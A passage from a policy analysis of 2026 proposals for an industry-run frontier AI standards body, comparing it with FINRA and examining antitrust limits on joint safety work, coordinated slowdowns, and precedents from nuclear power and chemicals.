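The Trump administration considered creating the body itself. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By then Sacks was promoting a weaker alternative based on the film industry's voluntary age ratings. He called a regulator that tested models before release "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

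Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the plan too, though accounts differ. The Next Web's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026) summarises a Politico story about a phone call between Zuckerberg and Trump in mid-August. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg had opposed the regulator. Another person said Trump had phoned Zuckerberg, who had asked only for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), like the official, reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Publicly, Zuckerberg argued that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China.

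The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three companies' plan on September 15. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described an authority that would have no government oversight and would write rules for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. It cited The Information and other reports.

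Two of these tasks could fill gaps. A common incident standard could cover break-ins like those of 2026, most of which probably fall outside the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. Certification could keep out incompetent auditors, but it would let three labs decide who is qualified to audit them, and they might not certify an auditor who had embarrassed one of them.

In late September the authority had a tentative name, a working group and several candidates for chief executive. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but its enforcement powers were still unsettled.

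On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord has four points and focuses on independent audits and strong internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg. He reportedly wrote the draft, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

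The accord has twice as many signatories as the authority has founders, and its signatories include the most prominent opponent of a regulator. It was probably easier to sign because it is voluntary and created no new body to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

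### What FINRA has that the authority would lack

Both Hassabis's body and the authority are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its member firms fund it and have seats on its board, although board members from outside the industry outnumber those from within it.

FINRA's power comes from the law, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. A firm that FINRA expels therefore generally can't stay in business. FINRA can also fine firms and suspend or bar individual brokers. The SEC approves its rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, reasoning that a private body with that much power probably needs closer government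 supervision.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokerage firms | Voluntary at first, with mandatory tests possible later | Voluntary |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not settled |
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
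| Role before a product's release | Small | Tests the model for up to 30 days | Sets standards for testing |

The authority would therefore lack compulsory membership and a government supervisor, and it might lack penalties too. The president couldn't easily add these by executive order. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency that the law explicitly allows to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. That permission concerns securities firms, so compulsory membership for AI labs would probably need an act of Congress.

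With so few members, the authority would also depend more on each one for funding. The average FINRA member pays about 0.03% of members' total contributions, although the largest firms pay much more. If three labs funded the authority equally, any of them could remove a third of its budget by leaving. To discourage this, the authority could require each member to deposit, say, $200 million, which the member would forfeit if it broke the rules or left. Members could agree to this by contract, without a new law.

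Even FINRA, which has legal powers, has critics. Kahn reports that its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them than spend enough on compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but did not apply the label to any firm in the first year, although SLCG, a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. As The Next Web points out, FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products, so its example offers little guidance on reviewing AI models before release, the main purpose of Hassabis's plan.

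### Other industry bodies and the view from smaller companies

The three labs already belong to a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founding announcement, lists safety research, better evaluations and a public library of solutions among the forum's aims. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The forum can't punish a member or stop a release, and it didn't prevent the 2026 break-ins at four of its members. If the authority has no real penalties either, it will do little that the forum doesn't, apart from certifying auditors.

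The Open Secure AI Alliance has more than 120 members. Only about five companies have frontier-scale compute, so nearly all of the alliance's members must lack it. The alliance can represent companies the authority would leave out, but it is less suited to writing detailed rules for training frontier models, because few of its members train them and 120 organisations would find it hard to agree.

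Founders disagree about self-regulation, and their positions partly follow their commercial interests. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to "who writes them, who gets to participate". Cohere competes with the three labs and scored lowest of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study of safety frameworks. Aaron Levie of Box and Jack Dorsey of Block, whose more established companies do not compete at the frontier, endorsed Hassabis's proposal. But that proposal was for a body with federal oversight and open-source representatives on its board, so they might not support the September version.

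### What antitrust law allows

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Some kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal "per se", so courts accept no justification for them. The labs' plans for working together fall across this whole range.

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What adds risk |
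|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings, such as a new way round a model's safeguards | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Sharing prices, launch dates or research plans as well |
| Setting common test standards | Rule of reason, usually lawful if the process is open and fair | Excluding a rival without a good technical reason |
| Pausing training or releases together | Uncertain, and possibly illegal per se as a limit on output | Companies policing the pause without a government order |

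A joint pause is risky under antitrust law even if the companies sincerely want it for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is dangerous. The labs' argument for a joint pause, that competition makes them cut corners, is similar.

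Courts have reason to be wary of such arguments, because companies have been accused of using joint safety work to avoid improving safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to delay the introduction of cleaner cars. The companies settled without admitting to this. AI labs could similarly agree on a weak test and promise not to go beyond it.

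Courts have held that close SEC oversight shields some self-regulation in the securities industry from antitrust claims. When the labs lost federal backing, they lost the prospect of similar protection as well as the enforcement powers.

Companies that want to collaborate already have some protection under antitrust law. The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration and state whether it intends to sue. Research groups and standards bodies can limit their potential damages by notifying the government, and officials can sponsor voluntary national defence agreements that protect participants against antitrust claims. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that such routes leave frontier companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a bill that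 Senators Banks and Schiff backed in July 2026 would add a narrow exemption for sharing threat information. It would not cover an agreement to pause AI development.

### The guidance inquiry and small firms

The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into what should replace them.

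The old guidelines had a safe zone for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered joint research if at least three comparable independent efforts remained. Neither would have helped the three labs much. Together they have about 74% of the compute of the five best-equipped developers, and only Meta and SpaceXAI would remain outside the collaboration, unless the agencies also counted Chinese labs. A group of start-ups could easily have stayed under 20%, so withdrawing the guidelines removed a protection that mattered mainly to small companies.

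New guidelines could restore that protection and set out how labs may share test results or design a standard. They would have less effect on a pause. Guidelines show companies when the two agencies are likely to sue, but they don't bind judges, and customers could still bring their own cases.

Those cases are the greater danger for a small company. People who win an antitrust case can recover three times their loss and collect all of it from a single participant, who has no right to make the others contribute. If an unlawful agreement cost customers $100 million, the $300 million award would be 1.5% of a year's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion and six years' revenue for one with $50 million. The large company can also have staff antitrust lawyers attend every meeting. A cautious start-up may stay away, which would leave the large labs to write the rules.

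### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the idea, according to The Straits Times. Altman later told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

The companies' support for a joint slowdown is conditional, mainly on competitors slowing down too. Anthropic's conditional safety commitments and Hassabis's January answer about a pause both depended on that. In his July essay, Hassabis wanted the proposed standards body to coordinate any slowdown. The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

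The administration's phrase expresses the main suspicion about the request. If the leaders slow down together under an exemption, they can save money on training without losing customers to each other, and they may use the time to entrench themselves. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". But the leaders would also take a commercial risk, because a slowdown gives everyone outside the agreement time to catch up. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The American labs could lose their lead if they paused for even six months.

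The calls to slow down quickly led to a lawsuit. On September 21, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a new antitrust case accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. A company may slow down on its own, and even say publicly that it hopes others will follow, but private discussions about timing would be much harder to defend.

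In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The government could instead order the slowdown. Companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, and an order could also bind Meta and other companies that would never join voluntarily. Such an order is unlikely under Trump, who has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and threatened companies that try to slow it down.

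Checking whether companies keep to a slowdown may be easier than it was a year ago. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one organisation could in principle compare each company's promises with its actions. METR's current agreements don't include this work, and it has no comparable team at Google.

### Nuclear power and chemicals

Two older industries formed self-regulatory bodies after disasters, with very different results.

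American electric utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that INPO greatly improved safety. The utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO's teams, which included staff from other utilities, inspected and rated each plant. The chief executives saw one another's ratings at a private annual meeting, where the executive with the lowest-rated plant had to face colleagues whose businesses it endangered. The industry's insurer later tied premiums to the ratings.

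Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent a scathing letter to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives left. Rees thinks INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power. The NRC's involvement also makes INPO's effect harder to judge, because the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and some of the improvement would have happened without INPO.

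The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared emissions from plants owned by members and non-members between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution from members' plants by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it.

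In those years Responsible Care had no independent inspections and did not expel companies that ignored the codes, so a heavy polluter could join for the good reputation and change very little. The program's members also ran many kinds of plant, which were harder to compare than nuclear reactors. Most members could expect to stay in business after an accident at another company's factory.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, they do similar work, and a catastrophe at one would probably bring strict regulation for all of them. But most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so an engineer who taught another utility how to prevent a fault didn't lose the company any customers. OpenAI and Anthropic would be teaching their closest competitor. The labs also have no insurer that could charge careless labs more, and Anthropic has warned investors that the insurance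 industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

INPO kept its plant reports secret from the public, which probably encouraged frank criticism. This secrecy was acceptable because the NRC inspected the same plants. The planned authority would have no equivalent of the NRC. State regulators could provide some outside pressure, especially once Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, but they would provide less if they let the authority decide who can be an auditor.
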